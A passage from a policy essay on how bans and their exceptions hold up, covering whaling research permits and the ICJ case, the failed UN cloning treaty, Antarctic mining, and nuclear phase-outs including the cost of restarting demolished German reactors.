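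Two Icelandic ships set out on 19 June 2026 and within days killed the country's first whales since 2023 (The Straits Times, *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt*, 2026). They stopped hunting on 20 September, having killed 93 fin whales. The quota was 150, but the licence reserved 34 of those for waters off the east coast, too far away to tow the carcasses to the whaling station. That left 116 in practice, and bad weather kept the ships in port for 25 days (Skessuhorn, *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið*, 2026).

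On 9 September, while the ships were still hunting, the government announced that it would submit a bill in February 2027 for a permanent whaling ban. The bill had been expected in the autumn, according to reports in June. The government has a majority in parliament, and the bill would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries with commercial whaling, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). However, a ban would cut short the five-year licence that an interim government gave the remaining fin whaling company in 2024.

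### Research permits

Article VIII of the whaling convention lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research and decide how many whales may be killed. The commission's scientists may criticise a programme but cannot stop it. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling the meat is lawful.

Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to end Japanese access to American fishing grounds (Statista, *Whaling no end in sight*), and began using this exception instead. In the Antarctic summer of 1987/88, the first season without the commercial fleet, a research fleet killed 273 minke whales. By 2005 Japan was killing 1,243 whales a year under permits in the Antarctic and the North Pacific. The commission repeatedly condemned the programme in non-binding resolutions between 1987 and 2001 (Wold and Kearney 2015, *The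 Legal Effect of Greenland’s Unilateral Aboriginal Subsistence Whale Hunt*).

In May 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, a programme that aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales each Antarctic summer. To decide whether the programme was "for purposes of scientific research", the judges asked whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, rather than trying to define science. This was an objective test, according to the court's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), so the private motives of Japanese officials did not matter, and the judges did not have to settle questions of scientific or whaling policy.

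On 31 March 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme failed the test. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) summarises the reasoning: Japan had given little analysis to justify its sample sizes, and the programme had no end date, had produced few results, and hardly cooperated with other research in the region.

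In the first eight seasons of JARPA II, Japan's whalers killed 3,642 minke whales, 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan never adjusted its catch targets and maintained that the smaller samples were still useful. But if 103 minke whales were enough in 2012/13, it is hard to see why the research needed a target of 850.

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. It left Article VIII in place and said only that it expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering future permits (ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*). Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then designed a smaller programme, under which it killed 333 to 335 whales in each of the next four seasons. In October 2015, before the new programme's fleet sailed, Japan excluded disputes over living marine resources from its general acceptance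 of the Court's jurisdiction, which blocked a second case of the same kind.

The new target was much lower than the old one, but the actual catch rose from an average of 199 whales in the four seasons before the judgment, when protesters' ships were obstructing the fleet. Because of the judgment, Japan lost one season of whaling and had to justify its numbers more carefully, but the exception remained open.

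### Subsistence quotas

Indigenous communities hunt under quotas that the commission approves. Their governments must document cultural and nutritional needs, and the commission's scientists advise on how many whales hunters can take from each stock. For example, according to the International Whaling Commission, hunters in Alaska and the Russian region of Chukotka could together land up to 392 bowhead whales from 2019 to 2025 and strike up to 67 in any one year, plus any unused strikes carried forward.

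The exception for subsistence whaling has hardly grown. Hunters killed 357 whales under it in 1986 and 365 in 2022. It covers groups that are easy to count and hard for outsiders to join, whereas any government can set up a research institute and use the exception for scientific whaling.

Even here, members disagree about what counts as subsistence. In 2012 they refused Greenland's request for a new quota by 34 votes to 25, with three abstentions. Some objected that restaurants in Greenland were selling whale meat. The stated need was also in doubt, because Greenland claimed 12 to 13 kilograms of meat from large whales per person a year, while a survey found that its Inuit ate about 10 kilograms, including meat from small species such as narwhals.

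Greenland then set its own quota and hunted in 2013 and 2014 without approval. Wold and Kearney argue that this breached the convention, because the Schedule leaves subsistence quotas to the commission. Denmark, which is responsible for Greenland under the convention, punished nobody. In 2014 members approved a quota that differed from the rejected one by only twelve minke whales. Greenland defied the commission and still got nearly everything it had asked for, which is a fairly good example of a member learning that a rule is optional. But it did return for approval, and its catch in the two disputed years stayed below 200.

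### The compromise of 2010

By the late 2000s, the International Whaling Commission's ban had not stopped commercial whaling, and its quota system had produced no commercial quotas. Hurd's *Almost Saving Whales* describes a diplomatic attempt to bring the hunt back under common rules. Whaling states would have accepted quotas below their current catches, a new sanctuary in the South Atlantic, and an end to objections and reservations, in return for their opponents accepting that some commercial whaling was legal.

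The plan collapsed at the commission's 2010 meeting in Agadir, Morocco, after campaigners on both sides turned against it. Mediators had assumed that opponents of whaling would prefer fewer dead whales to more. In Hurd's view, those opponents saw commercial whaling as either legal or illegal, and would not give up the ban in return for a smaller hunt.

With hindsight, refusing the draft may not have led to more whales being killed in the Antarctic. The draft would have let Japan take 400 minke whales a season there for five years and 200 a season for the next five, or 3,000 in total. Japan killed 2,131 over those ten seasons. But nobody in Agadir could have counted on the obstruction by protesters, the Court's judgment or Japan's later departure.

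### Japan leaves

Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018 and ceased to be a member on 30 June 2019. The next day, its whalers began an openly commercial hunt in its territorial waters and exclusive economic zone. News reports sometimes miss that the hunt is now commercial. In June 2026, Hürriyet Daily News still wrote that Japan claimed to be hunting for "scientific" purposes.

The table combines commercial and research catches and shows subsistence hunts separately. Each year includes the Antarctic season that began in that year.

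| Year | Japan | Norway | Iceland | Others | Total | Subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2,769 | 379 | 116 | 3,097 | 6,361 | 357 |
| 1991 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 288 | 341 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 639 | 39 | 0 | 1,921 | 389 |
| 2018 | 640 | 454 | 152 | 0 | 1,246 | 307 |
| 2022 | 270 | 581 | 148 | 0 | 999 | 365 |

Whalers killed roughly 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s, and the hunt was already shrinking when the moratorium began. It had almost disappeared by 1991, then grew more than sixfold by 2005 as Japan expanded its research programme and Norway resumed commercial whaling. On these figures, the exemptions weakened the ban for about fifteen years, though catches never came close to their earlier level.

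Japan killed fewer whales after leaving the International Whaling Commission, though many opponents had feared the opposite. It killed an average of 575 a year from 2016 to 2018 and 293 a year from 2020 to 2022. Most of the drop came from the Antarctic, where it stopped hunting. A non-member cannot use Article VIII, and the law of the sea obliges states to work through international organisations to conserve whales, so a commercial fleet in the Southern Ocean would have been hard to defend. Japan might have abandoned the Antarctic hunt anyway, since its factory ship was over thirty years old and the voyages depended on subsidies.

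The commission no longer has a say over Japan's hunt, but Japan still has some influence in the commission. Conservation groups believe that African and Caribbean members now represent Japanese interests there, dpa reports. Norway and Iceland remain members.

### The cloning treaty that failed

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. No government defended the practice, and the two sponsors wanted a quick agreement that covered only reproductive cloning and left each country free to allow or forbid research cloning.

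The United States, Costa Rica, the Holy See and many others wanted to ban both reproductive cloning and the cloning of human embryos for research. They argued that a treaty limited to reproductive cloning would implicitly approve of creating human embryos to destroy them, and that it would be hard to enforce because once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, somebody could implant one. Britain, Belgium, China and others replied that they would not sign a treaty that outlawed research they considered legitimate and hoped would lead to cures.

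In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone discussion of a cloning treaty for two years. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year. Neither side could win broad support for a treaty in 2004, and Italy proposed a declaration instead. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible ...". The wording is ambiguous enough for a supporter of research cloning to argue that it forbids no laboratory work. Even so, Britain voted against the declaration and said its own policy would not change.

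Governments agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, but failed to ban it because they could not agree on an exception. The whaling moratorium might also have failed in 1982 if Norway and Japan had been unable to formally object. Seven members voted against it, but because they could object, none had to choose between complying and withdrawing.

European governments had already avoided this difficulty in their 1998 cloning protocol, which leaves each state to define the term "human being". The Netherlands declared on signing that it meant only a person who had been born. A country could therefore ratify the protocol and still permit research cloning. Leaving the term open probably gained the protocol ratifications, but its members have not all banned the same thing.

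A binding United Nations treaty on human cloning might have made little practical difference, because nobody is known to have cloned a child in the twenty years since. But it would have closed the legal gaps in many countries before cloning became any safer.

### Research cloning where it is legal

Countries that permit research cloning provide a test of the American argument. Britain, Belgium, Sweden, Israel and Singapore allow it but make reproductive cloning a crime. Germany, Canada, France and Switzerland ban both. French law punishes research cloning with up to seven years in prison and reproductive cloning with up to thirty.

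No cloned child has been confirmed in either group of countries, so there is no sign that the exception has weakened the ban. This is weak evidence, because cloning is still too dangerous for any reputable clinic to attempt. Research also improves the early steps of the procedure, as the Oregon team showed in 2013 when it produced stem cells from cloned embryos, and a future clinic could use that knowledge.

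Australia's 2002 law banned both reproductive and research cloning. In 2006 the Senate voted 34 to 32 to allow research cloning under licence, while reproductive cloning remained a crime. The narrow vote suggests strong pressure from scientists and patients, and the exception let parliament yield to it without reconsidering the ban on reproductive cloning.

An exception can also turn likely opponents of a ban into its defenders. Ian Wilmut of the Dolly team, for example, received a British licence in 2005 to clone embryos for research on motor neurone disease. Under a German-style law, he would have had a professional reason to campaign for repeal. Demand for such licences then fell because Japanese scientists found in 2006 and 2007 how to turn ordinary body cells into cells resembling embryonic stem cells without cloning.

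Research permits weakened the whaling ban much more than research licences have weakened the cloning bans, probably because scientific and commercial whaling are physically alike. Both kill the whale, and the meat is sold in the same shops, so only the stated purpose differs. Cloning for research stops before implantation, usually with a fourteen-day limit on the embryo's growth, while cloning for birth requires a surrogate mother. An inspector or a court can therefore tell the two kinds of cloning apart without judging anybody's intentions.

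### Research and old reactors

The research exception in the Antarctic mining ban falls between the two. Russia has used it to look for oil, but nobody can sell a seismic survey the way Japan sold whale meat, and no country could justify a production well as research. Without the exception, the ban would have stopped much of the science that gives the treaty states a reason to be in Antarctica. So far the exception has relieved pressure on the ban, but the surveys it allows could one day show a company exactly where to drill.

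Nuclear phase-outs usually exempt reactors that are already running. In November 2016, 54 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to close each reactor after 45 years. Six months later, 58 per cent accepted a law that banned new plants but let existing ones stay open. Unless different people turned out, at least one voter in nine must have rejected the first proposal and accepted the second. The exemption seems to have made the ban acceptable by postponing its cost.

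The exemption only postpones the burden of a phase-out until the reactors wear out. Belgium's repeated extensions kept its phase-out policy in force for longer, but the country eventually abandoned it.

### Keeping objectors inside or teaching them to ignore the rule

Whaling supports both readings of what exceptions do, which is why Hurd calls the regime's success ambiguous. The moratorium made a catch of zero the starting point for every negotiation and greatly reduced the hunt. But it also pushed whaling states to the edges of the convention, where each relied on a different legal argument, so their obligations came to differ even though the rule was common to all.

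Hurd does not conclude that the law was irrelevant. Japan redesigned its hunt as research, and Iceland left and rejoined to obtain a reservation. Governments that thought the rule meant nothing would not have bothered. This seems right, although it shows only that they wanted their whaling to look lawful while they continued it.

The number of countries killing whales commercially or under research permits fell from five in 1986 to three in 2022. Peru gave up its objection without ever using it to hunt under the moratorium, and Russia has not used its objection since 1987. The idea that the rule was optional spread among states that already wanted to hunt, as when Japan replaced its objection with research permits, but it did not spread much beyond them.

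The argument that exceptions are useful because they keep objectors in the convention also has a gap, since it holds if membership restrains them. Exceptions kept Japan in for more than thirty years after the whaling moratorium began, and during most of that time it killed more whales a year than it has since leaving. The research exception gave Japan access to the Antarctic, which it could not get outside the convention. Norway's membership is easier to defend, because Norway reports its catches and takes part in the commission's scientific work, and it would have no obligation to do either if it left.

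Iceland will provide another case if its parliament passes the bill in 2027. The country would then give up a right that it left the convention and rejoined to secure, even though the commission's rules would not have changed.

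## Coalitions that defended the bans

No International Whaling Commission rule requires Iceland to stop whaling. If Iceland's parliament passes the bill to end the hunt, domestic opponents of whaling will have achieved what the commission could not. A ban already in force also needs domestic supporters, because the people who would profit from repeal will still want it after losing the first vote.

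In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why supporters are hard to organise when each has little at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban is worth one euro a year to each of 50 million people, and that lifting it would earn one company 20 million euros a year. The public would lose more than the company would gain. But few people would spend an afternoon defending one euro, while the company could afford to spend millions on lobbying. Each citizen also benefits from the ban whether or not they help to defend it, so most leave the work to others.

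Campaign organisations partly solve this problem. In a country of 50 million, if one person in a thousand gives 20 euros a year, a group has a million euros a year for investigators and lawyers. Olson's theory explains these donors poorly, because it assumes self-interest and they get nothing for their money. Most presumably give because they think the banned practice, such as whaling, is wrong.

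Japanese whaling fits the theory better. The industry is tiny, but Sustainable Security's *The Complex Drivers of Japanese Whaling Policy* (2017) warns against underestimating the whaling bloc inside the fisheries ministry.

### Watching Antarctica

Conservation groups formed the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) in 1978, when the treaty states were starting to discuss minerals. It sends observers to the yearly treaty meetings, where they can speak but not vote.

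In early 1987 Greenpeace set up a year-round base on Ross Island, near the American station at McMurdo. About four people spent each winter there. They photographed waste dumps, sampled polluted water and soil, and visited other countries' stations. In 1989 activists also blocked work on a French airstrip where blasting had killed penguins. Greenpeace removed the base in 1992, after the states had adopted the mining ban. An American group, the Environmental Defense Fund, sued over the burning of waste at McMurdo, and in 1993 an appeals court ruled that American environmental review law applied there.

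Since the Antarctic mining ban entered into force, governments have done much of the defending. Australia co-sponsored the 2016 resolution in which the treaty states promised to keep the ban "as a matter of highest priority", according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). ASOC attended that meeting as an observer, as did the association of Antarctic tour operators, whose members sell trips to an unspoiled continent (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban*).

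The states reaffirmed the ban again in 2023, a few months after protesters had met Russia's survey ship in Cape Town. The meeting decides by consensus, so Russia could have blocked either text but did not. However, governments gave up nothing by reaffirming the ban, so these decisions are weak evidence of how they would behave if someone found a rich oil field.

### Recruiting votes on whaling

Any government can join the International Whaling Commission for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) reports that membership grew rapidly between 1976 and 1982, mostly because wealthy countries that did not hunt whales joined. These new members made the three-quarters vote for the moratorium possible. Some may have had help with the cost. Michael Tillman, a former American commissioner, said that conservation groups had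 reportedly paid some countries' dues and travel, and that Japan later copied them. His statement comes from Knowledge (XXG), apparently a copy of Wikipedia, so it should be treated with caution.

Japan's recruits came later, as the commission grew from 40 members in 1991 to 70 in 2006. By 2005 Japan had the support of 25 members that received foreign aid, about 65 per cent of the total in that group. Landlocked countries voted on both sides, Mali and Mongolia with Japan and Switzerland and Luxembourg against it. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (Caron 1995) records that Antigua, St. Lucia and St. Vincent all voted for the moratorium in 1982. By the late 1990s they were voting with Japan.

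Before the 2006 meeting, Britain and its allies had tried but not yet managed to recruit Slovenia, Croatia and Israel, according to The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body*. All three joined within about a year.

These recruits helped deny Japan a simple majority, but the moratorium did not depend on them. Even if 20 of the 32 governments that voted against Japan's declaration in 2006 had been absent, the other 12 could have blocked a change to the catch limits. Recruiting mattered far more in 1982, when the moratorium passed with one vote to spare.

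### Whether Japanese aid bought votes

Accusations of bribery go back decades. In 2000 a former minister in Dominica said Japan was paying the island's dues to the commission, but Dominica's commissioner denied it (The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*). In 2010 reporters from *The Sunday Times* posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted votes against whaling, and secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating for bribes, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). The commission tightened its rules at its next meeting. The campaigner Regnery describes how, until then, a country could pay its dues in cash on the first day of a meeting and get its vote back.

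Japan defended itself by saying that it gave aid to nearly every developing country, including its opponents. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), Japan's alternate commissioner said that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much as St. Vincent. But India had nearly 10,000 times as many people, so St. Vincent received about fifty times as much per person. That difference does not prove bribery, because small islands tend to get a lot of aid per person from all donors.

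In *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, Miller and Dolsak (2007) compared the votes of 26 developing countries between 1999 and 2004 with the aid they received from Japan. Countries that voted with Japan received significantly more aid, even after controlling for their needs and trade with Japan. But when Dippel repeated the analysis, the result disappeared once he controlled for lasting differences between countries. For example, a country with decades of close ties to Japan might have received more aid for that reason.

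Dippel therefore measured how Japanese aid per person to individual countries changed after they joined Japan's bloc. He compared this with the change in their aid from the United States, Britain and France, which all opposed whaling. He then compared both changes with those in countries that had not switched sides. The data covered 148 aid recipients from 1982 to 2006. He allowed for population, income, trade and how often each country agreed with each donor at the United Nations.

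Japanese aid rose only after a country joined the bloc. It was about $9 per person higher a year after joining and about $18 higher from the second year on, compared with the roughly $7 per person that Japan gave the average recipient. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors began to fall about three years before a country joined. Those donors may have been punishing countries for siding with Japan, or Japan may have attracted countries that were already losing aid.

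The timing supports the charge that Japan rewarded votes but does not prove an explicit deal. Five small Caribbean islands account for much of the result. On an island of 80,000 people, $18 per person comes to about $1.4 million a year, so a vote was cheap for a government of Japan's size.

### American fishing sanctions

The United States defended whaling limits by threatening other countries with trade and fishing penalties. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the secretary of commerce can certify that a country is undermining the International Whaling Commission's work, and the president may then ban imports of that country's fish. Presidents were reluctant to impose these bans, and in 1979 Congress added the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, which automatically cuts a certified country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half.

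The threats worked best early on. After the secretary certified Japan and the Soviet Union in 1974, both agreed to respect the next season's minke quotas. In December 1978 a later secretary threatened to certify Chile, South Korea and Peru unless they joined the commission, and all three did. Even so, South Korea and Peru voted against the moratorium in 1982 and Chile abstained, according to Caron's list.

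In 1984 the American government promised not to certify Japan if it ended commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued to force certification and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings on 30 June 1986 and held that neither amendment required the secretary to certify Japan (Environmental Law Reporter's *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Soc'y* (1986)). Japan had agreed to withdraw its objection to the whaling ban only if the Court reversed the rulings. If the campaigners had won, Japan would have lost its fishing rights but could have gone on whaling commercially.

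The threat then lost its force because American boats were taking over the fishing grounds, which shrank F in the inequality to almost nothing. When President Reagan withheld all of Japan's fishing privileges in April 1988 over its research whaling (Reagan Library, 1988), Japan's allocation for that year was already zero. In 2000 the secretary certified Japan for research whaling for the third time (The White House, 2000), but no import ban followed.

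Caron argues that several whaling states would have opted out of the moratorium if the United States had not pressured them. This seems right for Japan, but Norway resumed whaling in 1993 under the same threat, which the United States did not carry out. Caron also warns that coercion can damage an organisation built on consent. In 1992 Iceland, Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands set up a rival body for marine mammals in the North Atlantic.

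### Whale-watching and the Antigua poll

A ban can also create its own defenders. Whale-watching was a small business when members of the International Whaling Commission voted for the moratorium in 1982. By 2008, about 13 million people a year went on whale-watching trips and spent about $2.1 billion, according to the International Fund for Animal Welfare, which campaigns against whaling. Tour operators have a large personal stake in living whales, unlike Olson's ordinary citizen.

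In Iceland, tour boats and minke whalers shared a bay near Reykjavik. In 2017 the government enlarged the area closed to whaling there, and in 2020 the main minke whaling company gave up, partly because its boats now had to travel too far. But tourism does not always drive out whaling, since the two coexist in Norway and Japan.

Campaigners in Antigua and Barbuda use the same argument about tourism. The country has never hunted whales commercially, but in 2022, 2024 and 2026 it submitted resolutions that could have reopened commercial whaling. CoreConsult surveyed 508 residents by telephone for the Antigua and Barbuda Ocean Trust between 26 May and 3 June 2026. OceanCare's campaign press release *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* reports that 64 per cent opposed commercial whaling and 68 per cent did not know that their government supported it. Some 52 per cent thought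 that blocking a South Atlantic sanctuary could hurt tourism.

A survey of 508 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so most residents probably oppose whaling. The figure on tourism could be above or below half. The sponsor favours one side, and the wording of the questions may have affected the answers. The lack of awareness fits Olson's theory, since few voters have a reason to follow a whaling vote in Tasmania.

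According to Gilkes's *Whose Whales?* (2026), eleven local groups asked the prime minister to withdraw the resolution. On 1 October they gave him a petition with 5,585 signatures from 87 countries and territories (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban*, 2026). Grenada withdrew the resolution the next day, but there is no evidence that the petition was the reason. The 2022 and 2024 versions had also been withdrawn. When asked in 2024 about a bargain with Japan, Antigua's commissioner pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?"

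### Green parties in government

Green parties in government could write nuclear exits into law. The German Greens governed with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005 and passed the phase-out of 2002. The law stayed unchanged for five years after they left office, until a centre-right coalition without the Greens extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The same coalition restored the exit after the Fukushima accident.

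Belgium's nuclear phase-out law outlasted the Greens' first departure from government but not their second. They lost most of their seats in May 2003, a few months after parliament passed the law, and did not return to the federal government until 2020. Their opponents amended the law in those years but did not repeal it. When the Greens left again in February 2025, parliament repealed the law within about three months, over the opposition of both green parties (Inayatullah 2025, *Belgian parliament scraps nuclear phaseout plan*).

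The burden of keeping the Belgian law probably explains the difference. In 2003 the first closure was still twelve years away, so a government that disliked the phase-out could leave the decision to a later one. By 2025 the law was closing reactors that the country was using.

Green parties are neither necessary for a nuclear exit nor enough to secure one. Austria rejected its reactor eight years before any Greens sat in its parliament, and a citizens' movement, not a green party, led Denmark's campaign against nuclear power. The Finnish Greens left the government in 2002 and again in 2014 in protest at new reactors, which parliament approved anyway. The party dropped its opposition to nuclear power in 2022.

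De Rougemont and Debiez (2026) report in *Phasing out nuclear power*, an article from the anti-nuclear movement, that twelve Belgian anti-nuclear, climate and peace organisations formed a common front after the recent reversals. The Swiss alliance includes doctors and the national solar energy society, whose members may gain business if the country builds no reactors. De Rougemont and Debiez also report that German campaigners collected 150,000 signatures against restarting reactors in a few days in early 2025. They name the Social Democrats' refusal and the advanced state of dismantling as other obstacles to a restart, so the effect of the signatures is hard to isolate.

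### The alliance against cloning

The campaign against reproductive cloning brought together people who disagreed about abortion and embryo research. Catholic bishops and anti-abortion groups in the United States objected to making human embryos outside the body and destroying them. Some feminists who supported abortion rights also wanted strict limits. Judy Norsigian, of the women's health group behind the book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, urged Congress to ban reproductive cloning. She also urged it to pause research cloning, because laboratories would need many eggs and women would have to take hormones to supply them. Scientific societies opposed cloning a child because of the danger and feared that a scandal would lead to a ban on their research.

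| Group | Main objection | If cloning became safe | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious conservatives | Making and destroying embryos | Still opposed | Opposed |
| Feminist health groups | Risks to women, children made to order | Probably still opposed | Divided, some for a moratorium |
| Scientific societies | Danger to mother and child | Many might accept it | In favour |

The groups opposed cloning children for different reasons, so one discovery is unlikely to change all their minds. Evidence that cloning was safe might win over many scientists, but not the bishops. These differences also kept the alliance from getting an American statute or a UN treaty, because its members could not agree on research cloning. The national bans that did pass have needed little defence, because hardly anyone makes money from cloning children or expects to.

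### Strong campaigns or weak opponents

Campaigners may simply have won where little was at stake. *British whaling policy in the 1970s* describes how Britain turned against whaling after giving up its Antarctic fleet. Australia did much the same. The campaign failed in Japan and Norway, where governments cared more about the hunt. Hurd finds that the commission stopped "all but the most highly motivated" whaling countries. Campaign groups also choose fights they think they can win and have reason to exaggerate their part in a victory.

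Critics of the campaigners have less reason to exaggerate their influence. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) complains that the environmental movement "hijacked" the commission and turned it into a protectionist body. It thus treats the campaign as decisive for the commission's policy, though not for the size of the hunt, which was already shrinking.

The failed 2010 compromise that would have legalised some commercial whaling is better evidence that defenders can keep a ban in force. In Hurd's account, the diplomats who drafted it lost their governments' support only after activists on both sides attacked it. Pro-whaling activists therefore also helped defeat the deal, and it might have failed to win three quarters of the votes anyway. But low stakes cannot explain why it collapsed when it did, because the value of whaling had not changed since the diplomats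 began work. No government has formally proposed lifting the Antarctic mining ban, so its defenders have never faced a similar test.

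## Loss of industrial capacity and skill

A ban needs fewer defenders once the industry that would profit from repeal has disappeared. After a government closes its reactors, the owners scrap equipment, suppliers find other customers, operators retire, and the regulator stops hiring people who can judge a reactor design. Starting again costs more each year, so fewer companies ask to do it and politicians hear less about repeal. This process is hard to reverse. In the inequality, it raises K, which is the main obstacle left after a parliament lifts a ban.

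### Whether a technology can be uninvented

The boldest version of this idea concerns nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, separate explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they learn by practice and from one another. Libraries preserve explicit knowledge, but a skill that nobody practises can be lost when the last people who had it die. If nobody designed a nuclear weapon for about two generations, a later government would have to reinvent the bomb in part, even if it had the old drawings.

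MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, shows how much the founders of the Los Alamos laboratory underestimated the work needed to turn physics into a working bomb. Their first plan, from autumn 1942, was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. One of the skills they had to learn was moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and they used more than 20,000 castings in eighteen months of tests. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to explode their own version, although much of that time went into producing plutonium.

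The usual reply is that reinvention is quicker than invention, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible and which approaches had worked. Nuclear power stations and makers of conventional explosives would have preserved related skills, and a crude weapon might need less skill than the ones governments have built.

In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much newcomers could work out about designing a nuclear weapon. It gave three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design access only to unclassified material, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they built nothing, so they never had to cast the explosives, and Livermore's experts calculated the outcome of any test they wanted to run. The experiment shows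 that outsiders can quickly recover the explicit part of the knowledge, but it provides little evidence about the tacit part.

The uninvention argument holds up only as a claim about delay. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a government down and gives others time to notice. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of skill as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

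When a country gives up nuclear power, the knowledge of how to run reactors survives because engineers elsewhere still run them. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* reports that former managers of German plants made this point in a letter to Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Plants of German or similar design are running or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina, so a German operator could hire or train people there. Germany is losing its plants, but it has lost less knowledge than the closures would imply.

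### Demolition in Germany

Since 2017 German law has required owners to dismantle closed reactors directly instead of sealing them for decades. In late 2024 Radiant Energy Group, a pro-nuclear consultancy, estimated how long it would take to restart some of them. The table gives its estimates for the six reactors that closed last, as reported in *Kernkraft* (Kremer and Marieni, 2025), a study for the German bank LBBW.

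| Reactor | Closed | State in November 2024 | Years to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokdorf | December 2021 | Largely intact | 1 |
| Emsland | April 2023 | Largely intact | 3 |
| Grohnde | December 2021 | Turbine gone | 4 |
| Gundremmingen C | December 2021 | Turbine, cooling system or both gone | 6 to 8 |
| Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 | April 2023 | Turbine, cooling system or both gone | 6 to 8 |

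The time since a reactor closed explains little about how long it would take to restart. Emsland and Isar 2 shut down on the same day, yet Isar 2 would take at least twice as long to restart. Brokdorf, which had been closed for over a year longer than either, would be the quickest. In Japan, the Takahama 1 reactor stood idle from January 2011 to the summer of 2023 and then went back into service, because its owner had kept and upgraded it. Nuclear closures become hard to reverse mainly because of demolition, which somebody has to order and pay for.

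Judging by two estimates, about six months of demolition added at least €2 billion to the cost of restarting the Emsland reactor. In November 2024, nineteen months after it closed, Radiant estimated that a restart would cost up to €1 billion. By May 2025, with demolition under way, Kremer and Marieni put the minimum at €3 billion. They reasoned that Emsland was by then in roughly the same condition as two Bavarian reactors had been when Radiant estimated that restarting each would cost up to €3 billion.

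If Emsland, with a capacity of 1,335 megawatts, ran 90 per cent of the time for another twenty years, it would produce about 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year. Repaying a restart cost of €1 billion over those twenty years at 7 per cent interest would take €94 million a year, or €9 per megawatt-hour. The figure rises to €27 for €3 billion and €63 for €7 billion, the top of Kremer and Marieni's range for a German reactor. According to Sandridge, in *Restarting Germany's Nuclear Reactors*, Radiant assumed that the plants could sell power at €100 per megawatt-hour. Repaying the restart cost would therefore take between 9 and 63 per cent of the revenue, before the owner had paid for fuel or staff.

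The estimate rose from €1 billion to €3 billion partly because different people made the two estimates. Kremer and Marieni thought Radiant's figure was too low even for an intact plant. They compared it with the cost of restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019 and has only about 60 per cent of Emsland's capacity. The owner plans to spend about €1.4 billion, which comes to €2.3 billion when scaled up to Emsland's capacity. If that was the true cost before demolition began, the six months added €0.7 billion.

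Dismantling a plant makes its closure harder to reverse only up to a point, because a new plant can be built if restarting the old one would cost more. Kremer and Marieni estimate that, even after several months of demolition, a restarted German reactor would produce power for €167 per megawatt-hour, all costs included, compared with €313 for a new one.

### Owners who no longer ask

None of the three companies that ran Germany's last reactors, RWE, E.ON and EnBW, wants to restart them. They cite the investment and licensing a restart would require, and the shortage of qualified operators. The public was more willing, with 55 per cent favouring a return to nuclear power and 36 per cent opposing it in a March 2025 poll.

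High costs alone do not explain why German utilities refused to restart their reactors. The utilities were already calling restarts "not economically viable" in November 2024, according to S&P Global's *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype* (2024). At the time, Radiant estimated that restarting Brokdorf would cost less than €0.5 billion. At €100 per megawatt-hour, a reactor of that size would bring in about €1.1 billion a year, so the restart would have cost less than six months' revenue. Either the estimate was far too low, or the owners feared something else, such as a later government closing the plant again.

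The owners have also signed demolition contracts for work that will take about fifteen years, and Kremer and Marieni expect that the state would have to compensate the companies for stopping it. Demolition can take much longer. At Lubmin, on the Baltic coast, the original plan was to finish dismantling an East German plant about ten years ago for €1 billion. The estimate is now €10 billion, with completion in the mid-2040s, according to DW's *Nuclear's cleanup cost threatens the expansion dream* (2026).

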